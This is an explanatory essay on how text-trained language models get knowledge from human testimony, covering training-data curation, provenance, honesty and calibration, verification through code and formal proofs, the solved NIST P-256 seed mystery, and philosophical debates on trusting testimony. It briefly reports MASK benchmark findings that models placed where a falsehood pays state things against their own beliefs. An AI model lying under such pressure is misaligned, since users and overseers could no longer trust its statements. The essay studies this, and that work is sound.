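# Truthfulness in AI Systems That Know the World Only Through What Others Have Written

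## What it means to know something only because others said it

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Its developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, which supplies nearly all its information about the world. If someone asks such a model why Seattle has a Space Needle, it will answer that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The answer is correct, but its basis is less obvious, because the model has never observed the tower or the fair.

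*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that anyone can use with OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool finds the longer stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, which contains about 3.2 billion documents. When OLMo produced a sentence about the World's Fair, the tool listed ten training documents with the same string of words. For most such documents, a user can click through to the address of the original web page.

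Liu and colleagues warn against reading that as an answer to the question. A match does not show that the document caused the output, or even supports it. The model processed those ten pages during training rather than when it replied, probably along with many others that put the fact differently, and they left only a slight change in its numerical settings. Few of the people who wrote the pages can have been at the fair, and most presumably got the fact from a guidebook or another website.

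People, too, know their own birth dates only because someone told them, and they learn most of what they know of history, science and politics the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes. But a person can check some claims directly, for example by visiting a tower they have read about, and often remembers who told them about it. A *text-trained model*, meaning a language model whose information about the world comes from written text, starts with neither advantage. Many current systems can also look at images, run code or search the web. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses the text-only case as a baseline for measuring what each of these abilities adds.

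### Testimony, sources and hearsay

*Testimony* here means anything that someone says or writes and offers as true, whoever they are and whether or not it is true. A neighbour's remark that the shop shuts at six is testimony, and so is a con man's sales pitch. Some philosophers want a narrower term. C. A. J. Coady's influential definition, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires among other things that the speaker have the competence or credentials to state the matter truly. Elizabeth Fricker puts no limit on the subject or on the speaker's relation to it. Her broader definition suits a model better, because a model trained on the web learns from a crank's page about vaccines as well as a doctor's, and the crank's page might not count as testimony under Coady's definition.

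Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In one, a statement is testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes it as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended. In this sense, an answer to a forum question about boilers in 2009 could be testimony for a language model, even though the person who wrote it was not addressing one.

Plenty of training text is not testimony in any of these senses. The OLMo tool also traced the line "I'm going on an adventure", from a Tolkien-style story, to hobbit fan fiction, which no one offered as true.

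An example from the same encyclopedia illustrates the other terms. You warn a friend not to touch a plant because it is Pacific poison oak. The friend asks how you know, and you reply that you heard it from Suneet, who lives in the area and knows a little about plants. Suneet is your *source*, a term that also covers publications and websites. Your warning is *hearsay*, a claim that someone passes on without checking it, relying only on a source. The word is not a criticism here, because hearsay is often true and is often all anyone has. In another version of the example, you heard it from Margae, who has a doctorate in plant biology and studies this plant. Your warning is still hearsay, but it has better support, and your friend can tell only because you named her.

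A *defeater* is a reason to think that a report is false or its source unreliable. Perhaps Suneet mistook ivy for poison oak last week, or a park sign next to the plant labels it as blackberry. (Philosophers disagree about whether the mere absence of defeaters entitles a hearer to believe, or whether the hearer also needs positive grounds for trust.)

*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on, here from Suneet to you to your friend. If your friend tells a third person that the plant is poison oak without saying where the claim came from, its provenance is lost. If Suneet later admits a mistake, nobody will think to warn the third person, who doesn't know that the claim came from Suneet. Many defeaters concern a claim's source, and someone who has lost track of the source cannot use them.

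### Where a model's information comes from

Developers call the first and much the largest stage *pretraining*. The program reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's settings so that the word that did come next would have scored a little higher. If the words of a text are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training looks for the settings that make this sum as large as possible over the whole collection:

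log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Language models are trained to predict text, and the training objective doesn't account for whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. It scores a false sentence the same as a true one if both are equally predictable. The text itself sometimes carries clues to its source, such as a byline, the words "according to the ministry", or the tone of a forum. These clues help with prediction, so training may lead the model to retain them.

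A language model in training usually gets a document's text and nothing about its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) give the example of a meme reading "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a sober biography of Apple's Tim Cook, which standard training treats as equal samples. When they put each document's web domain before its text for the first nine-tenths of training, a model with 1.6 billion parameters needed a third less text to reach the same average test score as one trained in the ordinary way. Trials with scrambled addresses suggested that the benefit came mainly from learning which documents belong together, rather than from the reputation attached to a domain's name.

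Much of the collected text is removed before a model is trained on it. The Allen Institute published its whole procedure for a later model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. They stripped out the page markup and filtered away spam, non-English text and other debris, which left about 38.7 billion. Two-thirds of those were exact duplicates of others, and removing these and then near-copies brought the total down to 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a reprint can be kept while the original is discarded. They also deleted web links from the academic papers in the collection.

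Removing duplicates is mostly sensible, because a thousand copies of one press release all come from one source, and a model trained on all of them would learn the release a thousand times over. But it also discards the number of copies, which Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge is a weak sign of quality. They then reintroduced repetition by using a small program to score each page for quality. In their illustrative schedule, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The program was trained to recognize quality largely from chatbot conversations and popular explanations on a forum, so it could presumably give a high score to an explanation that is clear and fluent but wrong.

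Later training is shorter and uses answers rather than raw text. The Olmo team used worked examples of good responses, then pairs of responses in which one was better, then rewards, many of them for results that a program could check. This stage is mostly meant to shape how the model behaves, but it also introduces new claims. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examined the stock reply in which a model denies being conscious. The reply was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small, curated set of dialogues used afterwards. It therefore comes largely from whoever prepared the dialogues, yet the model gives it in the same tone it uses to state the boiling point of water. Training on what people prefer has a further weakness as a guide to fact. Reynolds predicts that it should improve how well a model converses before it improves how far the facts can correct the model.

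*Retrieval* means fetching documents while answering, so that the model reads them alongside the question. This restores some of the lost information. A fetched passage can include its title and address, and a correction published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. In a model with no such route to new information, as Reynolds stresses, no new change in the world can affect the output after training ends. Still, retrieval identifies only the last source in the chain, and that page may itself be hearsay. There is also no guarantee that the answer came from the fetched page. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, call this the major limitation of the method, along with its failure to help with what the model already absorbed in pretraining.

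They also showed that the loss can be avoided, but only if a model is taught where its information came from. Standard pretraining doesn't do this, so they attached an identifier to each document in a set of invented biographies and taught a model to give the identifier along with its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, later raised the precision and recall of such citations by up to 32 points with exercises that link content to document names.

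### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A railway clerk tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 10:40. The statement is *truthful* if the train does leave at 10:40, and *honest* if the clerk believes it will, even if the train doesn't. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true, so judging it takes many statements. If the clerk is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the departures given a 90% chance will go as stated.

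Now suppose that the timetable on the clerk's desk is last month's, and the train leaves at 10:15. The clerk has said something false but has not lied. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) draws this distinction for machines. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest one states what it believes. A system can be honest and still "deluded", the paper's word for having false beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes the clerk's kind of error as incompetence and reserves dishonesty for stating what a system itself assesses as false. Usage varies, though. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls a model truthful if it sincerely asserts only what it believes, which is honesty in the terms used here.

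It can be hard to say what a model believes. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a model may complete one sentence about the capital of Germany with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and counted it as having a belief only if the answers agreed. They then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as drafting a misleading press release, and compared what it wrote with that belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

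A person can say something true and honest without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case in which Fred, who is normally reliable, tells Wilma that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. Fred made this up, but Barney happened to be there. If Wilma repeats the story, she speaks truly and honestly, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows it, because Fred's lie was true only by luck. One definition that Fierro and colleagues review treats knowledge as true belief with a justification. For a text-trained model, the justification for most facts about the world has to come from somebody's report.

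This is why handling sources is a matter of honesty in such a system, as well as accuracy. The clerk could have said "The printed timetable has it at 10:40", which would have been honest, and true even though the timetable was wrong. It would also have told the traveller where to look for the mistake. Instead, the clerk made a *flat assertion*, a claim stated as fact with no source and no sign of doubt. This is a small fault in a clerk, since everyone knows where clerks get their times. But a reader usually can't tell whether a model's flat assertion comes from a census, a press release or a joke.

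Defining honesty only as a match between statement and belief, whatever the quality of the belief, is better for catching lies, and the MASK test depends on that definition. But it seems too easy to satisfy as a full account of honesty. A model that had read only one government's press releases would pass by repeating them faithfully. Stating something without qualification also implies that the speaker has good enough grounds to do so, and a speaker can misrepresent those grounds while believing every word. Anthropic also leans toward a broader view when it describes honesty as partly a practice of "continually tracking the truth" and refusing to deceive oneself.

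Anyone who builds or judges such a model first needs to distinguish what it got from others from what it can work out or check, decide how far to trust a report by default, and calculate how reliable sources are and what their agreement shows. The model then has to learn from good and bad sources in training, weigh sources that disagree when it answers, and set its confidence when it has only people's word to go on. Finally, it has to trace a claim to its source, say openly that the claim is second-hand, and avoid repeating a false claim with more authority than the source gave it.

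## Separating what a model was told from what it can work out or check

A text-trained model will give 1962 as the year of Seattle's World's Fair and 391 as the product of 17 and 23. The date can only have come from people who wrote about the fair. The product may also have appeared in the training text, but the model can calculate it too. To be honest about its grounds, a model has to distinguish these cases. That distinction assumes that the model has been told something, which isn't obvious, because training adjusts a program's settings to predict text.

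### Does training on text count as being told?

When a neighbour says that the shop shuts at six, she vouches for it, and you decide whether to take her word. Reynolds argues that a text-trained model does neither. It inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a participant. During training it cannot ask the neighbour how she knows, and nothing in the procedure corresponds to deciding to believe her. When it later repeats the closing time, it doesn't take responsibility for the claim as she did. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what models write, calling it "pseudotestimony" because most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and current AI systems probably have no intentions.

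This argument seems to exclude too much on the receiving side. A historian who reads Samuel Pepys on the Great Fire of London can't question him, and he wasn't writing for her, yet her beliefs about the fire still rest on his word. Reynolds could reply that the historian at least weighs what Pepys wrote, whereas pretraining adjusts the model's parameters by the same rule whether the text comes from Pepys or a forger. That reply seems right about pretraining, but it is much less convincing about a page the model fetches while answering, because the model can compare that page with others and reject it.

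In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examined a different view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, on which a model is more like a library than a librarian. The words in a library's books get their meaning from the people who wrote them, and on this view a model's new sentences also borrow their meaning from human writers. This explains how a model could pass on a fact without believing it, as a library does. But unlike a library, which keeps its books separate and labeled by author, a model can blend the lives of two people with the same name into a false biography that no author wrote, even when every source was right. Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise the problem that a model can coin a name for something new, which is hard to explain if all its meaning is borrowed.

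Reynolds adds that borrowed meaning is too weak a standard, because propaganda is meaningful too. A model trained on propaganda also inherits the results of corrections, but people made those corrections to suit an audience or a party line. Training text can give a model indirect contact with the facts only if people corrected the text against the facts and the effects of their corrections survived both the selection of the text and the training.

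One could also argue that nobody tells the model anything, and that it observes text as a scientist observes data. A model can learn from the dates of complaints that people complain about boilers mostly in winter, even if nobody has written that. The best evidence for this view is probably Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only sequences of moves. Although no one had described the board to it, the model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed its predictions.

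Othello is a favourable case, though, as Reynolds points out, because the list of moves completely determines the position. A list of forum posts doesn't determine the state of anyone's boiler. If a model observes that ten pages date the fair to 1962, it has learned something about ten pages. It can get from there to the fair only if the people who wrote them were right, or copied from someone who was. (Reductionists about testimony think that human hearers, too, need reasons to make that step.)

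An account of honesty may not need to choose between these views. Bell suggests treating an AI system like a human testifier where the comparison helps, and dropping the comparison where it breaks down. The same approach works when the model is the hearer. The comparison breaks down over trust and responsibility, but a model, like a human hearer, depends on what others have told it. If everyone who wrote about the fair had put it in 1963, the model would give that date, whether we call this trusting, storing or observing. If every web page gave 17 times 23 as 390, a model that only remembered the answer would be wrong, but one that multiplied correctly could still be right.

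### What a model can get without taking anyone's word

Deduction is the most familiar way to go beyond what one was told. A model that has read that Ada Lovelace was born in December 1815 and died in November 1852 can work out that she lived to 36, even if no one ever wrote that down. But the age is only as reliable as the two dates, which the model got from reports. Developers sometimes have a model reason through a question many times and take the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*. This can catch reasoning errors but not a wrong birth date, because every attempt starts from that date. Reynolds classes the method as a way to strengthen internal agreement, not as an outside check.

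Running code gives a model information that isn't in its text. A program crashes or fails its test whether or not the model predicted that it would, and the model can use the error to revise the program. But the run shows only that this program, given this input, produced this output. If the input was a table of unemployment figures, the resulting average is only as trustworthy as the table.

Mathematics needs no such table, so a model can go furthest there without relying on anyone. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Only five of the contestants solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

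Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step of a proof against fixed rules. Someone who runs the kernel has to trust it, but doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, human or machine. Somebody still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to make sure they express the intended problem and not an easier one. Lean also lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, so anyone checking a proof carefully has Lean list everything the proof assumes. A model that states a theorem merely because it has read that someone proved it is passing on hearsay, even if anyone could check the proof.

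Images and sensors give some models access to physical things. A model that receives a photograph of a thermometer can read 38.5 °C off the dial. It can't check whether the thermometer is accurate, and it relies on the user to say whose temperature it is. Reynolds distinguishes this live input from training images, which people selected, framed and captioned, so what a model learns from them about the world is partly those people's testimony.

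Training can also reward results that a program has verified, such as code that passes its tests or a proof that Lean accepts. A skill that a model acquires this way is not testimony, since nobody told the model which steps would work. Reynolds grants that the facts correct the model during this training, within the limits of what the tests cover. That correction stops when training ends, so a model that learned arithmetic against a checker still can't tell whether today's sales figure is right. And if the checker compares answers with a list that people wrote, the reward teaches the model to agree with those people.

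All of this assumes that a check can find and correct errors, and Reynolds gives five conditions for that. The relevant fact must be able to reach the system, the system must be able to register a mismatch, and the checker must not simply repeat the original error. The mismatch must also be specific enough to act on, and the response to it must improve the answer in time. If a monitor correctly detects that a thermometer has drifted but everyone ignores the alert, only the last condition fails, and the readings stay wrong.

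Developers who use one model to check another should worry most about errors the two models share. Reynolds proposes measuring how often the checker repeats the first model's mistakes and how often it interferes with correct answers. The checker's overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors they share. Two models could each be right 95% of the time and make the same mistakes the other 5%, so the second would catch none of the first's errors.

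### The elliptic-curve seeds

In one recent case, a computation overturned the recollection of the person who should have known best. It concerned ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, which show that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The method depends on curves of the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

and the US standards agency NIST published a set of them in 2000. For nearly all values of b the signatures should be secure, but someone could in principle pick a b that made them easy to forge. To guard against this, the standard gives a 160-bit number called a *seed* for each curve, and derives b by putting the seed through a hash, a function that scrambles its input unpredictably. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) "with no explanation or justification", in the words of Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). So the agency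 could have tried seed after seed until it found a curve it could break. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that the suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator.

In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas of the NSA to ask where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English message but could no longer remember its wording. In one recollection, quoted by Anthropic, he said the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and that Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, had forgotten the details too. An acquaintance reported that the phrase was closer to "Jerry deserves a raise" and that Solinas had tried every similar phrase he could think of without finding a match.

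Solinas died in early 2023. That October, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the missing phrases and invited password crackers to look for them. He called the story a rumour, warned that "some of the details in the second-hand recollections" could be wrong, and said he didn't mind how anyone found the answer. He also told searchers that the inputs were probably English phrases mentioning Solinas, followed by a counter. Nobody had a better lead, so people searched for phrases of that form.

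In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude. The employee left out the passphrase story, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, and the model solved the problem in under 30 minutes. (It may well have met the story in its training data.)

*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude investigated the seeds after searchers, including some at Anthropic, had tried passphrases and failed. Claude tested the hypothesis that the NSA's program had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator, and wrote code to look for signs of one. Some of the seeds, when split into 32-bit pieces, had a zero bit at the start of every piece. That would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times, but the standard generator lrand48 always produces this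 pattern because it returns only 31 bits at a time.

The generator keeps a 48-bit number X and updates it by the rule

X → (aX + c) mod 2⁴⁸

where a and c are fixed. The rule also runs backwards, so anyone who recovers X at one point can step back to the number that started the sequence. The seeds of the curves in the equation above keep fewer bits of each X, and Claude recovered the rest with a standard technique for such puzzles, lattice reduction. The starting numbers were clock readings, in seconds since 1970, and all fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

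The result is easy to check. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed it with his own version of the procedure. If the generator starts at 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and its output is split into blocks of 20 bytes, the 1,842nd block is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves. Coincidence is not a serious possibility. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, so even with 2¹³ blocks for each second, the procedure reaches only 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The probability that it would produce an unrelated seed by chance is therefore about 2⁻¹²¹.

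Valsorda uses a similar count to weigh the suspicion against the NSA. If the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had barely 30 bits of choice. The technique that Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described for planting a weak curve used 70 bits. Some details remain unexplained, such as why the agency skipped block 876 of the same run, which would also have given a usable curve.

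Cook concludes that Solinas acted in good faith and that his memory had faded. The computation shows that the recollection was wrong and leaves little room for a backdoor, but it can't show what anyone had in mind in 1997 or how a clock reading came to be remembered as a joke about a raise.

Solinas was about as good a witness as one could want, since he was describing his own project. The computation could disprove his account only because the seeds survive, digit for digit, in a public document. Text can carry 160 bits without loss, so a text-trained model had the same access to this evidence as any cryptographer. It seems fair to say that the model observed this evidence rather than being told it, though few past events leave traces of that kind.

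### A procedure for sorting claims

Fierro and colleagues list several things that might justify a model's belief: tracing it to training data, deriving it step by step, citing a source, or perhaps just a well-calibrated probability. They leave open which of these are good enough. For sorting claims, derivation differs from the rest, because tracing or citing a claim identifies whose report it is and leaves it a report. A workable procedure goes like this:

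1. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately.
2. For each part, ask whether it follows from definitions or from other claims. If it does, derive it, and then sort those other claims as well.
3. For what remains, ask whether any check available now would come out differently if the part were false. If so, run it, and note exactly what it showed.
4. Treat everything else as only reported, and keep whatever is known about who reported it.

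A part that the model could check but hasn't checked belongs under step 4 until someone runs the check. Here is how five claims come out:

| Claim | Derivable | Checkable now | Only reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no largest prime number. | All of it | A formal proof, by running Lean | Nothing |
| Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on Sunday 20 July 1969. | That 20 July 1969 was a Sunday | What date a given archive has | The landing and its date |
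| Aspirin lowers the risk of a second heart attack. | The size of the effect, given a trial's figures | Whether the published figures add up | What the patients took and what happened to them |
| Franklin Roosevelt said that "the only thing we have to fear is fear itself". | Nothing | Whether a given transcript has these words | That the transcript is faithful |
| P-256's seed came from a generator started by a clock. | Nothing, without running the generator | That the generator produces the seed | That the NSA supplied it |

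A model can prove that there are infinitely many primes by giving Euclid's argument that the product of the primes on any finite list, plus one, has a prime factor that isn't on the list. It helps to split a claim when a model can check only part of it. If a text said that the Moon landing happened on Monday, July 20, 1969, a calendar calculation would expose an error without any other source, though it couldn't show whether the weekday or the date was wrong. Rerunning the statistics from an aspirin trial checks only the arithmetic, though users may take it for an independent check on the drug. The numbers come from the clinicians who recorded them, so a trial with invented patients could pass.

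A model should look up the wording of a quotation whenever it can, even if the quotation seems familiar. Reynolds predicts that training on text preserves general patterns better than exact details such as quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. A model probably has Roosevelt's line right because so many people have repeated it, but it could also produce an equally fluent sentence and attribute it to a minor minister who never said it.

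### Why tools leave most claims about the world second-hand

The result of a check has to depend on the facts, and for most of history, any such check that a model can run today relies on a record somebody made. Observatories still bounce laser light off a reflector that the Apollo 11 crew left on the Moon, which is a very direct test of a historical claim, but a model with a search tool reads the observatory's account of the test. Similarly, a model that searches for news of this morning's earthquake finds accounts by reporters and officials, which are the same kind of source it had in training, only more recent.

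The same goes for reported measurements. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the figure comes from a working instrument with a log and a calibration record, a change in the sample would change the number. A text-only model could write the same sentence because such numbers are typical of lab reports. A model that looks the figure up in yesterday's database is in between, because it has a real measurement but would miss any overnight change.

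To separate these cases, Reynolds proposes giving a model two sets of clinical questions, one answerable from guidelines and the other requiring a current measurement of a patient. Retrieval should help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool should help with the patient questions. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against treating records and measurements as different kinds of access. The prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have run the experiment yet.

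An answer from a tool can still be something the model was told rather than something it worked out or checked. A calculator's output depends on the numbers someone typed in, and a database returns what a clerk or another program entered. When one AI agent tells another that all the tests pass, the second agent has only a report until it runs the tests itself. Search tools can also fail while still returning what looks like a source. Reynolds mentions an out-of-date index, a passage cut off halfway, and a page that matches the wording of the question but not its subject. Even when the search works perfectly, it usually returns a page by someone the model knows little about, and the model has to decide whether to believe it.

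## Deciding how far to trust a report by default

You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have no reason to trust or distrust her. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) uses this exchange to ask whether you may simply believe her. This is a question about *default trust*, the trust a hearer gives a report before learning anything about its source. Philosophers have argued about it since the eighteenth century, and it is pressing for a text-trained model because strangers wrote nearly everything the model reads.

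### Hume, Reid and the two principles

Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that experience is our only reason to trust testimony. We believe witnesses because we have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". Our trust in a report should therefore depend on how reliable that kind of report has proved. Hume thought hearers should grow suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few or of doubtful character, when they have an interest in what they say, or when they say it too vehemently. He also thought a report was weaker evidence the more unusual the event it described.

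Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume says he "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled frost. A model that finished training in 2024 and then fetches a report of some unprecedented event in 2026 is in a similar position, and might reject a true report for a respectable reason.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and professor, argued against Hume in 1764 that people trust each other by nature. He called this disposition the principle of credulity and paired it with a natural tendency to tell the truth. If trust came from reasoning and experience, Reid argued, it would grow along with them, but small children believe whatever they hear and become warier as people deceive them.

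Hume's modern followers are *reductionists* and Reid's are *non-reductionists*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes reductionists as treating testimony like inference, which puts a heavy burden on the hearer, and their opponents as treating it like perception or memory, which puts a light one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a principle for each side:

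- *Positive Reasons* (reductionism): a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if (a) the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and (b) the hearer has no undefeated defeater.
- *Presumptive Right* (non-reductionism): a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if the hearer has no undefeated defeater.

An undefeated defeater is a reason for doubt that nothing else the hearer knows cancels. Suppose you believe a plant is poison oak, but a park sign labels it blackberry. The sign is a defeater until you learn that vandals swapped the signs. Both sides accept that defeaters matter. They disagree about clause (a), which the word "ultimately" makes very demanding. Under that clause, you may trust a newspaper because a friend recommends it only if your reasons for trusting the friend end in something you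 saw, remembered or worked out for yourself.

### How much can anyone check?

*Global* reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. They would conclude that a friend who says he has a puppy does have one, because people mostly say true things. C. A. J. Coady objected that gathering this evidence is circular. You ask Bill to confirm what Alice said, then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable, and to check Carly you need Alice or Bill again, or a fourth person who must also be checked. (Statisticians face the same circularity when they estimate how reliable sources are from how often they agree.) He added that you could escape the circle only by personally confirming a great many facts about history, medicine and biology, which nobody has time to do.

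Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, shows how much we depend on what others tell us. Even your belief that you think with your brain rests on other people's word. A scientist who runs her own experiment still trusts the labels on the chemicals. The Royal Society's motto was *Nullius in verba*, "on no man's word", yet its members in seventeenth-century England constantly relied on each other's word. Drawing on a study by Steven Shapin, Lipton reports that they mostly trusted gentlemen, partly on the theory that a free man had no motive to lie and partly because doubting a gentleman would have had unbearable social consequences. Even people who vow to trust nobody can evidently adopt a questionable default about whom to trust.

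Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that the global project is hopeless, since children acquire their language and their picture of the world by trusting the people who talk to them. She also thinks it is unnecessary. Your friends are probably very accurate about what music they like and less so about politics, and the average accuracy of everything people say is little help in judging either. Her *local* reductionism requires only that a hearer have grounds to trust this speaker about this statement.

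Fricker was answering an argument with two premises: people plainly gain knowledge from testimony, and hearers generally can't confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy. The argument concludes that hearers must have a right to trust without confirmation. Fricker rejects the second premise. She defines a speaker as trustworthy about a statement P if the speaker says P sincerely and is competent about P. Competence here means that if the speaker sincerely said P, P would be true. A hearer can often find evidence of both sincerity and competence without already knowing whether P is true.

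The word "would" matters here because Fricker wants trustworthiness to be a fact about the speaker, separate from the hearer's other evidence for the claim. If competence required only that, as things stand, she doesn't sincerely say P unless P is true, then anyone who already knew P could call her competent while knowing nothing about her, and her word would add nothing.

She asks hearers to stay alert for signs of trouble, but not to vet every speaker as a security service would. If they notice no such signs, they may take the speaker to be sincere. They may also assume the speaker is competent on everyday matters that people nearly always get right, such as their names, where they work and what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, they need to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. These defaults depend on facts about the community, and wouldn't hold in one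 where people often lied about where they worked.

Critics raise two main objections to this position. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) argues from psychologists' research on lie detection that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly, so the effort achieves very little. Others object that the demand for positive reasons excludes people who clearly do learn from testimony. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check her parents' record. A traveller who has just arrived in a country seems justified in believing a passer-by who tells him his hotel is three blocks down the road, though he knows next to nothing about the passer-by. Kenyon replies that the traveller can still use the context. Fricker later adopted a mixed view that requires positive reasons of adults but not of very young children.

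### The blogger and the aliens' notebook

Non-reductionists can easily account for the child and the traveller. Under Tyler Burge's version, the *Acceptance Principle*, a person may accept any claim they understand that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. As Graham explains, Burge starts from the idea that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it. He also requires that the hearer's capacity to understand and believe speakers work properly, and that it reliably lead to truth in *normal conditions*, roughly those in which it developed. A hearer who unknowingly ends up among habitual liars is still entitled to believe them.

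Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but doubts that Burge can derive it from the nature of reason alone. Speakers may instead be reliable because of how human societies happen to work. This matters for a model because, if the principle depends on social facts, someone has to find out whether those facts hold for web pages. Burge's first step, which infers a rational author from intelligible text, is also weaker now that a language model can write an intelligible page that no person has read.

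Critics of non-reductionism usually object that it permits gullibility. Fricker calls the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating" and gives the example of a random blogger. A reader may have no specific reason to doubt the blogger, but believing everything such bloggers post seems irresponsible.

Jennifer Lackey has a stranger example, which Perrine sets out in detail in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. It looks like a diary in English, and he reads on the first page that tigers ate some of the aliens while they were exploring Earth. Sam has no evidence against this, and the diary is in fact accurate. Lackey thinks it would still be irrational for him to believe it. The aliens might customarily deceive people, their "diaries" might be science fiction, or the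 language might only look like English, with "not" used to affirm things.

Perrine replies that Sam does have a defeater. As an adult, he knows many ways testimony can go wrong. He can dismiss most of them for human writers because he knows how rarely they happen, but he has no such experience with aliens. If Sam had merely found the diary in the forest and assumed that a person wrote it, he would not have this doubt and could gain knowledge from it. So could a four-year-old Sam, who hasn't yet learned how testimony fails. On this view, learning more about testimony raises the standard a hearer has to meet.

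This defends non-reductionism against the example but weakens it. If general knowledge of how reports fail, combined with an unfamiliar kind of source, is enough to cancel the presumption, then an educated adult will lose the presumption fairly often. Perrine insists that a lack of evidence for the source isn't by itself the defeater, since claiming that it was would concede the reductionist's point. But in practice Sam would remove his doubt by getting evidence about alien diaries, as a reductionist would have told him to.

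Lackey's own position places requirements on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs some reasons that don't come from testimony, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, which even a child might have. The speaker must actually be reliable, so a lucky guess by an unreliable witness doesn't produce a justified belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have argued that some hybrid views like this one face the old objections or create new ones.

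### What reductionism would mean for a text-trained model

The strict principle has an awkward result when the hearer is a text-trained model. Positive Reasons requires grounds for trust that don't ultimately rest on reports, and the model has no direct experience of the world to supply them. It would therefore have no justified beliefs about the world, except perhaps about the texts it reads.

The usual local remedy doesn't help a text-only model. If your friend keeps announcing new puppies, you can go to his house and look. A model checking a newspaper's record has to compare it with court records, rival papers and later histories, all of which are testimony too. Fricker mentions a hearer who treats speakers like barometers, looking for correlations between the sounds they make and the state of the world. She doesn't count what this hearer learns as knowledge from testimony, but a text-only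 model couldn't even look for those correlations, because it has the speakers' words and no separate access to the world.

A reductionist might try to avoid this conclusion in three ways, the most promising of which uses explanation. Lipton proposes in *Alien Abduction* (2007) that we believe what someone tells us when its truth would be part of the best explanation of their telling us. Gilbert Harman, in a passage quoted in the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, breaks this into two inferences. We first infer that a speaker says something because he believes it, not because he stands to gain. We then infer that he believes it because he saw it happen, not because he hallucinated or misremembered it.

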